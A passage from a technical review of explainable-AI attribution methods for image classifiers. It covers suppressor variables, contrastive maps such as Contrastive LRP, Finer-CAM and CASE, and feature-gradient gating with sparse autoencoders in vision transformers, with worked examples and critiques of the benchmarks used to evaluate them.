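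PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the harder *XAI-TRIS* image problems, except that edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. It did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions, where it placed 96.9 per cent of its importance outside the lesions, compared with 97.1 per cent for LIME and 89.4 per cent for integrated gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the regions with very high importance, PatternLocal's maps came closest to the lesions.

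They had also tuned the methods' settings, including PatternLocal's, against the known answers, which a user with real photographs doesn't have. They warn that PatternLocal may fail on natural images because it needs training pictures in which the same position shows roughly the same thing. Photographs of birds or lab coats rarely meet that condition.

The watermark study raises a different doubt, because its maps depended more on brightness and contrast than on a feature's association with the class or the model's use of it, at least in the small networks tested. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on the uneven or the even set explained 2 or 3 per cent. If the maps had reflected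 the use of a suppressor variable, the watermark should have received more importance in networks trained on the even set than in networks that had never seen one, but it received less. Clark and colleagues then retrained the networks with dark pixels, rather than bright ones, coded as high numbers. For three of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it, at least in networks that had trained on watermarked pictures.

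### Association with the class or use by the model

Haufe, Wilming, Clark and their colleagues call credit for a suppressor variable a false positive. They propose that a method should give an input importance only if the input is statistically associated with the class. Their main argument is that crediting other inputs can mislead people who read the map. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model would use the patient's sex to correct the marker. Wilming and colleagues observe that a doctor who saw sex highlighted might conclude that it affects the risk of disease. A doctor who knew that it doesn't might distrust a sound model.

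The opposing view is that a map should show what the model used. A common formal requirement called sensitivity supports this view. It requires that an input receive some importance if changing that input alone changes the prediction. In the earlier example, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, replacing x₂ with 0 changes the output from −1 to +2, which reverses the prediction. No map can satisfy both sensitivity and the association rule here, because x₂ must receive some importance under the first and none under the second.

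Defenders of the association rule can object that the replacement creates an impossible case. Both inputs contain the same noise, so in the real world a noise level of 0 would also have changed x₁ from 2 to −1, and the output would have stayed at −1. Similarly, changing the sunlight in the bird photograph changes both the wing and the wall but not the answer. On this reading, the model is insensitive to lighting. *Explainable AI needs formalization* suggests that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature".

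But if someone crops out the wall or pastes the bird onto another photograph, the wing and the background no longer share the same light, and the subtraction adds an error instead of removing one. Clark and colleagues accept that a change in a suppressor variable's distribution can harm a model's performance on new data. An auditor who wants to know when the classifier will fail needs to see the wall in the map, even though the wall is not associated with either form of the bird.

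The association rule can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. In one *XAI-TRIS* problem, every picture contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two shapes match. Any single pixel of the T is light in half the pictures of each class, so by itself it is no more associated with the class than a background pixel is. The benchmark still counts it as important because its designers used the shapes to define the classes. *cc-Shapley* makes the general point that variables can carry information together that none of them carries alone. Telling such inputs apart from suppressor variables requires knowing how the pictures were produced, which nobody fully knows for ordinary photographs.

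Much of the dispute depends on what the map is for. A scientist looking for signs of a disease wants inputs associated with it, so a map that credits x₂ would be wrong for that purpose. A developer deciding which inputs the model can do without needs to see every input it uses, including x₂. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes both needs and concludes that no single explanation can meet them. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map by keeping only inputs that appear in both. When z = −1 and n = 3, that would keep x₁ and drop x₂. If x₁ retained its ordinary contribution of +2, the combined map would again support the rejected class.

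### How common suppressor variables are

Synthetic images show that suppressor variables can exist and that many attribution methods assign them importance, but not how common such features are in large networks trained on photographs, because the researchers added the shared noise themselves. The models in these benchmarks are also small. *Explainable AI needs formalization* asserts that suppressor variables are widespread in real data but gives no count, and Wilming and colleagues call the practical effect of these variables "hard to estimate".

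Real features are also rarely as completely unrelated to the class as x₂. If pale birds more often live in sunny places, the brightness of the wall both corrects the reading of the wing and predicts the class. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much importance such mixed features should receive.

A negative contribution is also not enough to identify a suppressor variable. Šula's estimate that face features lowered the score for academic gown would fit a network that had learned to treat faces as counter-evidence, or one that subtracted the effect of faces from some other feature. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to check whether faces are associated with the class in the data and whether removing the face feature lowers accuracy. If there is no such association but removing the feature still lowers accuracy, it is a good candidate for a suppressor variable.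 The watermark study shows why accuracy on altered pictures alone is not enough. Networks trained on the even set scored about 0.89 with or without watermarks, which could mean that they subtracted the mark or that they had learned to ignore it.

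## Tests of maps that compare a class with its rivals

Deciding whether an input is a suppressor variable takes knowledge of the data that researchers rarely have, whereas contrastive attribution needs only the model. It gives less weight to evidence the classes share, but keeps any suppressor variable that affects the predicted class's lead over its rivals. Researchers have made this comparison in several ways since 2018, and the resulting maps can differ a good deal.

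### From equal penalties to weighted rivals

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, first showed that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) barely distinguishes between classes. LRP starts from a class's logit and works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs. The maps for the top three classes of several ImageNet classifiers, and for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred, were almost identical. Relevance can pass only through units that were active for that image, and the same units are active whichever class is being explained.

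Their remedy, Contrastive LRP, draws a second map for "the other classes" and subtracts it:

R_contrast = max(0, R − R_other).

Propagation for the second map starts either from the target's logit spread evenly over all the other classes or from the target class with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed. In photographs of a zebra with an elephant, plain LRP highlighted both animals whichever of the two classes was being explained, while the contrastive version highlighted only the animal that matched that class.

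Gu and colleagues masked a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at each map's highest point and recorded the fall in the correct class's score. On AlexNet, the average fall grew from 0.162 with LRP to 0.209 with the evenly spread version. On the deeper VGG16, it grew only from 0.371 to 0.384, and an older method, guided backpropagation, did better than both with 0.448. Yet guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, replaced the weights in a network's last layer with random ones and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between guided backpropagation's maps before and after. If such a method can win the masking test, the test is weak evidence of whether a map separates classes.

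Gu and colleagues concede that their maps for similar classes still look similar. Spreading the penalty evenly across the rival classes makes this likely. With 1,000 classes, each rival receives 1/999 of the penalty, so when the class is basenji, an Irish wolfhound receives the same share as a teapot.

Equal penalties can also produce a wrong map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) shows this with a toy network that has three outputs and a hidden unit strongly connected to the target class. The penalties from the other two classes cancel that unit's relevance completely, and Contrastive LRP then assigns relevance to the wrong input. The paper's own method starts the backward pass from the gradient of the softmax. The target class c receives p(c)(1 − p(c)), and each rival n receives −p(c)p(n).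 These values sum to zero, as in Contrastive LRP, but each rival's penalty is now proportional to its probability. For the basenji photograph, with probabilities of 0.870, 0.118 and 0.012, the starting values are 0.113, −0.103 and −0.010. The wolfhound accounts for about 91 per cent of the penalty, compared with half under equal penalties.

Iwana and colleagues also made the masking test harder by using the second most probable class, which is often a less conspicuous object in the same picture. Masking the peak of their map lowered that class's probability more than masking the peak of any other method's map, at every patch size. Masking the peak of the plain LRP map raised it, presumably because the peak lay on the main object. Their method did badly when the object filled the whole picture, or when the target was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce, and the penalties for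 the other objects outweighed it.

### Explaining the probability

The same weighting works for most gradient methods, as Wang and Wang (2022) showed in *Why Not Other Classes?* They write the contrastive attribution of a feature as

φ_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s φ_s, where α_s = p(s) / (1 − p(c)),

and φ_s is the feature's ordinary attribution for class s. The weights α_s are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Taking class c's own term out of the average in the softmax derivative gives

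∂p(c)/∂a = p(c)(1 − p(c)) · [∂z_c/∂a − Σ_{s≠c} α_s ∂z_s/∂a].

The factor in front is the same for every activation, so the weighted map is the map of the probability, up to scale. A user can compute it by starting the backward pass from the softmax output instead of its input.

Wang and Wang compared this weighted map with two simpler rules. Subtracting the plain average over the other 199 classes of a bird dataset left the Grad-CAM map almost unchanged, because the rivals' positive and negative attributions largely cancelled. Subtracting only the strongest rival gave the top two classes the same map with opposite signs, since each is the other's strongest rival. That rule also ignores the third class. In one picture, the bird's head supported the third-ranked shiny cowbird more than the first-ranked groove-billed ani, though it supported both, and only the weighted map showed this difference.

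In their main test, they kept only the regions that a map marked as positive for a class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined score. They used pictures in which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. On the bird dataset, the runner-up's share was 0.290 before blurring. Keeping only its positive regions raised the share to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted version. Keeping only its negative regions should lower the share. With the weighted version the share fell to 0.137, but with ordinary Grad-CAM it rose to 0.418, slightly higher than with the positive regions.

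In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) rebuilt the experiments and found the same pattern, with the runner-up's share rising from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759. They had to correct another experiment, in which Wang and Wang nudged each pixel in the direction that a map indicated. The published formula was meant to keep each pixel close to its original value, but its bounds were too wide to restrict any pixel. The distance actually used was 0.003, not 0.001. After these corrections, the published result held. Nudges based on ordinary gradients mainly raised the logit, while nudges based on the weighted version raised the probability and the accuracy. The reproduced heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, a difference that Eriksson and colleagues attribute to undocumented drawing choices.

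Their main criticism is that all of the tests score a map by probabilities, so a map of the probability should naturally do better than a map of the logit. They also ran the blurring test on the pictures that Wang and Wang had left out, where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1. The top class's share was 0.985 at first, and keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the weighted version. When the model is confident, many rivals often have similar, tiny probabilities, so the weighted average behaves like the plain average and its parts mostly cancel. The negative regions still differed, with shares of 0.442 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.351 for the weighted version.

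Vision transformers were harder to explain. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned one on photographs of food, and most of its Grad-CAM maps bore no visible relation to the picture. They attribute this mainly to the mixing of information between patches. A method that traces attention back to the input patches worked better. When the model rated a picture about equally likely to be pad thai or a rice dish, this method highlighted noodles for pad thai and rice for the rice dish, and the contrastive version did so in more detail. They give only example pictures for this part, which show that the method can work on transformers but not how reliably.

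### Sorting evidence within one class, and projecting onto a pair

The method that Ruiz and colleagues propose, Disentangled Masked Backpropagation, divides the evidence for a single logit into positive, negative and non-discriminative parts. For any one picture, many convolutional networks act as a linear function, because each unit is either on or off. The method gives each filter a mask between 0 and 1 at each position and makes two backward passes. One multiplies by the mask and yields a contribution y⁺, and the other multiplies by one minus the mask and yields y⁻. The remainder, y⁰ = y − y⁺ − y⁻, is the non-discriminative part. For each picture, an optimiser then adjusts the masks to minimise

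y⁻ − y⁺ + |y⁰|,

which pushes the positive and negative parts apart and the total of the remainder towards zero. The map leaves the remainder out.

Ruiz and colleagues tested this by adding pixels to a blurred picture, highest-ranked first, and recording the labelled class's probability. The score is the average probability, and higher is better. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50 network, it was 0.26 without any separation, 0.51 with separate positive and negative parts, and 0.57 when the remainder was also penalised. With VGG16, penalising the remainder added only 0.02. In a second test, they added the lowest-ranked pixels first and recorded the probabilities of the other labelled objects in the picture. Penalising the remainder made no difference for ResNet-50 and lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.16 for VGG16. Separating evidence for the class from evidence against it therefore produced most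 of the gain, and penalising the remainder added relatively little.

"Non-discriminative" has a narrow meaning here because the method uses only one class's logit. A dog face that raised every breed's logit by 3 would count as positive evidence for a basenji. Removing such shared evidence requires a comparison with at least one rival class.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use exactly one. They worked with RoBERTa, a language model, which turns a text into a list of numbers h before a last layer scores the labels. If w_c and w_r are the last layer's weights for the predicted label and a rival, then u = w_c − w_r is the direction that separates them, and they replace h with its projection

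(u uᵀ / uᵀu) h.

Any direction at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so the projection can remove all such directions and leave the difference between the logits unchanged. Unlike suppression in a map, the projection changes the last layer's input, so it also shows what effect the discarded evidence had.

One of their datasets contains short biographies labelled with 27 professions. When the model predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns lowered that label's share against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, but its share against "composer" by only 0.02 points. About nine in ten paralegals in the data are women, compared with fewer than four in ten attorneys. The model was using gender as a shortcut to distinguish two similar jobs, and comparing "paralegal" only with "composer" would have made this effect look negligible.

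Jacovi and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities moved when they kept only the separating direction. For predictions of "attorney", the divergence was 2.2 when the rival was "paralegal" and 0.5 when it was "DJ". The evidence that distinguishes an attorney from a paralegal is only a small part of the evidence for "attorney". The evidence that the two professions share had ruled out most other professions, and a comparison between these two would omit it.

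### Finer-CAM

In Grad-CAM and related methods, known as class activation mapping, each channel k of the chosen layer is a coarse grid A_k that shows where some pattern occurs. The map for class c is

ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A_k),

where α_k^c is the channel's weight for the class and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Finer-CAM changes only the weight:

α_k^c − γ · α_k^d,

where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. By default γ is 0.6, and the method averages the result over the three most similar classes before applying ReLU.

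When Grad-CAM uses the last layer before a linear classifier, its channel weights are proportional to the classifier's own weights. Comparing a blue grosbeak with a grandala therefore requires only the grandala's weights, not a picture of a grandala. Suppose a channel for blue bodies has a weight of 1.0 for both birds, and a channel for the grosbeak's wings has a weight of 0.5 for the grosbeak and −0.5 for the grandala. Subtracting 0.6 times the grandala's weights from the grosbeak's lowers the body's weight to 0.4 and raises the wings' weight to 0.8, so the wings become the brighter region.

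The body is fainter but still visible because, with γ at 0.6, evidence that both classes share equally keeps 40 per cent of its weight. For the same reason, the function g that Srinivas and Fleuret added to every logit would still affect the map, and only γ = 1 would remove its effect.

Subtracting the grandala's finished heatmap from the grosbeak's would give a different result from Finer-CAM, because ReLU has already removed the negative values. If a patch of wing scores 1 for the grosbeak and −2 for the grandala, Finer-CAM gives it 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2. The patch is 0 in the finished grandala map, so subtraction leaves it at 1 and loses the evidence against the grandala. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps produced noisy pictures, while Finer-CAM kept the background clean.

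Tests of the method used a linear classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder. The datasets include Birds-525, with 525 species; CUB, with 200 species; and Cars, with 196 car models.

| Score | Dataset | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative confidence drop, top 5% of pixels masked (higher is better) | Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| | CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| | Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 |
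| Localization (higher is better) | CUB | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| | Cars | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Birds-525 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| | CUB | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| | Cars | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Deletion is the ordinary masking test, with the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. Localization is the share of the map's total that lies inside a box around the object. Zhang and colleagues introduced the relative confidence drop in the same paper. If p and p* are the probabilities before and after masking, it is

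(p(c) − p*(c)) − (p(d) − p*(d)),

where d is the most similar class. This is the fall in the gap between the two classes. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.6 for the grosbeak and 0.3 for the grandala. If masking the wings changes them to 0.4 and 0.5, the relative drop is 0.4. If masking the body changes them to 0.3 and 0.1, the relative drop is only 0.1, although the grosbeak has lost more probability than before.

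The score is thus higher for maps that highlight what separates two classes, which is the basis on which Finer-CAM selects its channels. The gains show that the method works as intended, but not that its maps better explain the class's own score. The deletion results suggest little improvement there. Even the small deletion gain on Birds-525 is uncertain, because the paper's supplement gives a score of 0.080, slightly worse than Grad-CAM's, for what seems to be the same configuration.

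The supplement also reports the same tests with another image encoder, DINOv2, on five datasets and with three kinds of activation map. The relative drop at 5 per cent rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell in the other, from 0.042 to 0.036. Deletion worsened in 11, improved in 2 and stayed the same in 2, though it never changed by more than 0.006.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the full deletion curve is the wrong test for a map of fine details, because most of the curve measures the effect of masking everything else. Their results on Birds-525 give this some support. As they raised γ, the fall in the target's own probability after masking the top 5 per cent of pixels grew in much the same way as the relative drop, so at least the highest-ranked details mattered to the class itself.

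The localization gain is harder to interpret. A map scores well if it highlights only the bird, whether or not the classifier relied on the bird alone. In one CUB image, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach, and Finer-CAM dimmed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the beach may have biased the prediction, and they treat the dimming as noise removal. But if the beach did influence the prediction, the cleaner map is less informative about that bias.

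### Newer tests of class sensitivity

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, propose a test that needs no masking. They draw maps for a picture's two most probable classes, take the top 5 per cent of pixels in each, and measure the overlap. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below half. Most of the five common activation-map methods they tested, across four convolutional networks and two datasets, failed.

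A method can fail this test even when its maps are accurate. A blue body raises the logits of both the grosbeak and the grandala, so accurate maps of those logits should overlap. Passing is also weak evidence by itself, because two random maps would share only about 5 per cent of their top pixels. Williamson and colleagues therefore also test how masking affects the predicted class's probability. On that test, their own contrastive method, also called CASE, mostly matched the other methods, much as Finer-CAM did on the deletion test.

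CASE takes the target class's gradient and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of its rivals:

g_c − (g_c · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ,

where g_c is the target's gradient and ḡ the rivals' average. If the two gradients were parallel, nothing would be left to draw. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no residual below a millionth of the original gradient's length. That excludes empty maps, but a threshold so low would not catch a map drawn from a residual of, say, 1 per cent.

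The most exact of these methods comes from Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. They use HiResCAM, a kind of activation map whose values add up exactly to the class's logit when the classifier's last layer is linear and has no constant terms. They prove that one could add any pattern at all to the maps of every class without changing the prediction, which generalises the heatmap that Lerma and Lucas moved to a corner. The difference between two classes' maps is immune to this. It adds up to z_c − z_r, and the whole set of differences determines the probability:

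p(c) = 1 / Σ_r exp(−(z_c − z_r)).

For the basenji, which leads the wolfhound by 2.0 and the lab coat by 4.3, this gives 1/(1 + e^−2.0 + e^−4.3) = 0.870. Recovering the probability requires the map for every rival, because a single map averaged over the rivals contains too little information. The accounting is exact only for positions in the last convolutional layer, and each position may draw on a wide area of the picture.

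### How the choice of rival changes the map

The basenji example shows how much the rules differ. The table treats each feature as one channel with an activation of 1.

| Feature | Logit only | Minus plain average of both rivals | Minus weighted average of both rivals | Finer-CAM, wolfhound as rival | CASE, wolfhound as rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
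| Pointed ears | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All four contrastive rules rank the ears first, but the face keeps 9 to 47 per cent of its original value, depending on the rule. Changing the rival has a larger effect than changing the rule. With the lab coat as the only rival, Finer-CAM would give the face 2.88 and the ears 1.5, the same order as in the logit map.

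Maps of real pictures also depend on the choice of rival. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow finch, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar birds Zhang and colleagues chose as the rival. On Birds-525, Finer-CAM's relative drop was 0.198 with the second-ranked class as the rival, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth. The result with the fourth was no better than that of Grad-CAM, which uses no rival. Relative drop measures the gap to the most similar class, so these differences partly reflect whether the map and the test used the same rival.

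Researchers choose rivals in different ways. Finer-CAM uses the classes most similar to the target, and the weighted rule uses the model's probabilities for each picture. CASE uses the classes that the model most often confused with the target on a validation set, so the rivals are the same for every picture of that class. *DiffCAM* (2025) replaces the rival class with a group of real examples, which may belong to the same class as the picture, so a user could ask what sets one basenji apart from other basenjis.

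*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, recommends the closest alternative as the usual rival for fine-grained classes. That suits someone who wants to know why the model chose a grosbeak over a grandala, but an auditor may need a different comparison. Setpal and Liu studied a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures that showed every waterbird by the water and every landbird on land. The background supplied 46 per cent of its prediction score on average, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 41 per cent when the backgrounds no longer matched the birds. With only those two classes, a contrastive map would show the background, because it separates them.

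In a classifier with hundreds of species, a gull's closest rivals are other coastal birds. Water would raise the gull's logit and theirs, so a map comparing them would dim the water, even if it was the reason the model scored woodland birds low. Comparing the gull with a woodpecker would make the water visible in the map again, but an auditor would have to suspect the background before choosing that rival.

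## Tests of gating attribution with sparse-autoencoder features

Feature-gradient gating, the method that dimmed the faces of the komondor and the badger, does not require anyone to choose rival classes, as contrastive maps do. It takes an existing attribution map for vision transformers and brightens or dims each patch according to the SAE features active there. Šula described the method in his thesis of January 2026, and a workshop paper, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, followed in June. The gated maps did better than the originals in tests of faithfulness, but it is much less clear that they did so by suppressing generic concepts, because the gate's formula does not compare classes.

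### How the gate works

The original map comes from TransMM, a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021. In each layer of a transformer, a table of attention weights, A, records how much information each patch takes from every other. These weights make a poor explanation by themselves, since a patch can receive a lot of attention and still count against the class. TransMM therefore multiplies each weight by ∇A, the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to that weight. It discards the negative products and averages the rest over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights:

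Ā = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A).

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another table, R, keeps track of how relevant each patch is to every other. It starts as I, so that each patch is relevant only to itself, and each layer adds to it:

R ← R + Ā R.

Besides the patches, the transformer has an extra token that collects information for the final classification. After the last layer, that token's row of R is the attribution map. None of its values can be negative, so evidence against the class can only appear as dark areas.

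Feature-gradient gating computes one more number for each patch. At a chosen layer, the SAE turns the patch's activation vector x into feature activations f_k. Let D_k be the direction that the SAE's decoder assigns to feature k, and let g be the gradient of the target logit with respect to x. Then D_k · g estimates how much the logit would rise for each extra unit of the feature. Multiplying this by the feature's activation gives its contribution, and the patch's score is the total:

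s = Σ_k f_k (D_k · g).

In a hypothetical patch, an eye feature has an activation of 2 and raises the logit by 0.4 per unit, while a grass feature has an activation of 3 and lowers it by 0.1 per unit. Their contributions are 0.8 and −0.3, which add up to a patch score of 0.5.

The next step compares each patch with the others in the same picture:

ŝ = (s − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the patch scores from their own median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. A few extreme patches would distort a mean and a standard deviation much more than these two measures. The gate is then

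w = c^tanh(κŝ).

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, which keeps the gate between 1/c and c. The parameter κ sets how quickly the gate approaches those limits. The table shows some gates for a picture with a median score of 0.2 and a scaled deviation of 0.4, using κ = 0.5 and c = 10.

| Patch score s | Normalised score ŝ | Gate w |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −2 | 0.17 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
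| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 5.8 |

The method multiplies the patch's column of Ā by its gate, which scales the patch's contribution to the other tokens up or down, and then updates R as before. This happens after the model has made its prediction, so the gate doesn't change the prediction.

Because the gate is centred on the median, about half the patches in every picture get a gate below 1. The patch that scores 0.1 in the table raises the class's logit, yet it loses a quarter of its weight because the typical patch raises the logit more. A dimmed patch may therefore contain evidence against the class, nothing of interest, or weaker support than the typical patch.

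### Scores on three datasets

Šula tested the method on three classifiers. The first sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy. The second recognises six anatomical landmarks in endoscopy images of the digestive tract. The third is CLIP, which he tested on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. He used Pixel Flipping (the cumulative masking test) and two other measures.

SaCo (Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient) sorts the image patches by attribution and divides them into groups of equal size. The tester masks one group at a time, leaving the rest of the image intact, and records how far the predicted class's probability falls. A pair of groups is correctly ordered if masking the group with the higher attribution causes at least as large a fall as masking the other. Each pair's weight is the difference between the two groups' attributions. The score is the weight of the correctly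 ordered pairs minus the weight of the others, divided by the total weight, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose three groups have attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking each in turn lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The map ranks the two groups with the lowest attributions in the wrong order. The correctly ordered pairs have weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the incorrectly ordered pair has a weight of 0.2, so the SaCo is 0.6.

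Faithfulness Correlation masks random sets of 20 patches and records how much the logit falls each time. The score is the correlation between these falls and the summed attributions of the masked patches. Because this test uses logits, it counts shared evidence in full, whereas SaCo uses probabilities and gives it less weight.

The table gives the results on held-out test images. The rows marked "shuffled" are a control in which Šula paired each feature's activation with another feature's direction.

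| Dataset | Map | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Pixel Flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | Gated | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | Gated, shuffled | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | Gated | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | Gated, shuffled | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
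| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | Gated | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | Gated, shuffled | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The gated map had the best score in all nine comparisons. SaCo rose by 0.048 on chest X-rays, 0.152 on endoscopy and 0.087 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain means the share of weighted pairs in the right order rose from 62.5 to about 67 per cent. Faithfulness Correlation rose by 0.133 on chest X-rays and by about 0.045 on each of the other two datasets. The older project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution*, gives an endoscopy SaCo of 0.727, which the final thesis replaced with 0.656.

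The Pixel Flipping score improved clearly only on chest X-rays. The gain on ImageNet was 0.31 points, or 3.5 per cent, and the gain on endoscopy was not statistically significant. Šula's significance test treated the gated and plain maps as separate samples although they came from the same images, so it may have missed small but consistent differences. He suggests that TransMM already finds the most important patches, which largely determine the score, and that the gate mostly dims mid-ranked patches that matter little. He leaves testing this to future work. If he is right, much of the improvement is in the dimmer parts of the map, where readers are least likely to look.

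Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Šula chose the layers, κ and c separately for each dataset by running the same three tests on validation images, whereas plain TransMM had no such settings. The chosen settings differ so widely that a patch two deviations above the median gets a gate of about 43 in the chest X-ray configuration, 5.8 in the ImageNet one and 1.6 in the endoscopy one. Testing on held-out images rules out simple overfitting to the validation set, but it doesn't show which settings to use for a new model.

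Another weakness of SaCo is that a gate, like any method that multiplies attributions, can raise the score just by exaggerating differences between groups that the original map already ranked correctly. In the example with three groups, if the brightest group's attribution rises from 0.6 to 6.0 and nothing else changes, the order stays the same and the two faint groups are still ranked wrongly. But SaCo rises from 0.6 to 0.97, because the correct pairs now carry nearly all the weight. Pixel Flipping would not change, because it depends only on the order.

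In the supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, the ImageNet validation scores for increasing values of c, with gates in layers 3, 4 and 9, show a pattern that fits this.

| Measure | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaCo | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.426 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.321 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Pixel Flipping (lower is better) | 8.149 | 8.139 | 8.305 | 8.515 |

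Between c = 5 and c = 20, SaCo kept rising while Pixel Flipping got worse. The paper used c = 5 for ImageNet. In the thesis, which had used other layers, raising c to 50 with κ at 0.5 increased the SaCo gain over TransMM to 51.4 per cent and also improved Pixel Flipping, but the gain in Faithfulness Correlation was only 3.5 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent at c = 2. Tuning the gate on SaCo alone would therefore make it too strong. However, exaggeration can't fully explain the SaCo gains, since the shuffled gate lowered SaCo on two of the three datasets.

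TransMM is also no longer the only sensible baseline. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) traces the problems of gradient-based methods on transformers to imbalanced gradient flow, and corrects it by pruning and scaling the backward paths. *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with gradients, as TransMM does, but skips some layers. The thesis does not compare its method with either, so its results show that gating improves TransMM, but not that gated TransMM is the best map available.

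The tests mask pixels. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that masking can be a poor guide to a patch's importance, because evidence for a class forms through interactions between patches across layers. Faithfulness Correlation is especially vulnerable to this problem on ImageNet because the CLIP model divides a picture into only 49 patches, so masking 20 of them removes about two-fifths of the picture.

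### What the SAE contributes to the score

The thesis motivates the SAE with a patch that contains both a dog's eye and some background texture. An ordinary gradient mixes the two, while an SAE separates them into features and shows which one matters. But the method then adds the contributions up again. Since the same gradient multiplies every feature's direction, it can move outside the sum:

s = Σ_k f_k (D_k · g) = g · Σ_k f_k D_k = g · x̂,

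where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the patch's activations, without its constant term. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* gives this derivation in its supplement.

The patch score therefore depends on how well the SAE rebuilds the activations but not on how it divides them into features. In the invented patch, eye and grass contribute 0.8 and −0.3, which sum to 0.5. Suppose a worse SAE merged them into a single feature that nobody could name, with the direction 2D_eye + 3D_grass and an activation of 1. Its contribution would also be 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the gate would be the same.

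If the reconstruction were perfect, the score would be g · x, which can be computed without an SAE. The ImageNet SAEs reproduce about 98 per cent of the variance in the activations at the layers the paper selected. The SAE-based score could still differ from g · x, because the gradient may point mostly along the small part that the SAE misses. The supplement describes this part as orthogonal to the learned features, which is doubtful because 49,152 features in a 768-dimensional space will normally span the whole space. The missed part may also include information that matters to the prediction.

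Shuffling the decoder's directions removes the link between features and concepts, but it also ruins the reconstruction. If the eye feature's activation multiplies the direction for red cloth, and every other feature is similarly mismatched, the sum no longer resembles the patch's activations. The shuffled control thus compares a sensible estimate of each patch's effect with a scrambled one. Its poor results show that the gate needs a correct patch score, which a method with no features might also supply. Šula took the control as strong evidence that the improvement depends on what the features mean, because he assumed that shuffling left the activation statistics and the quality of reconstruction unchanged.

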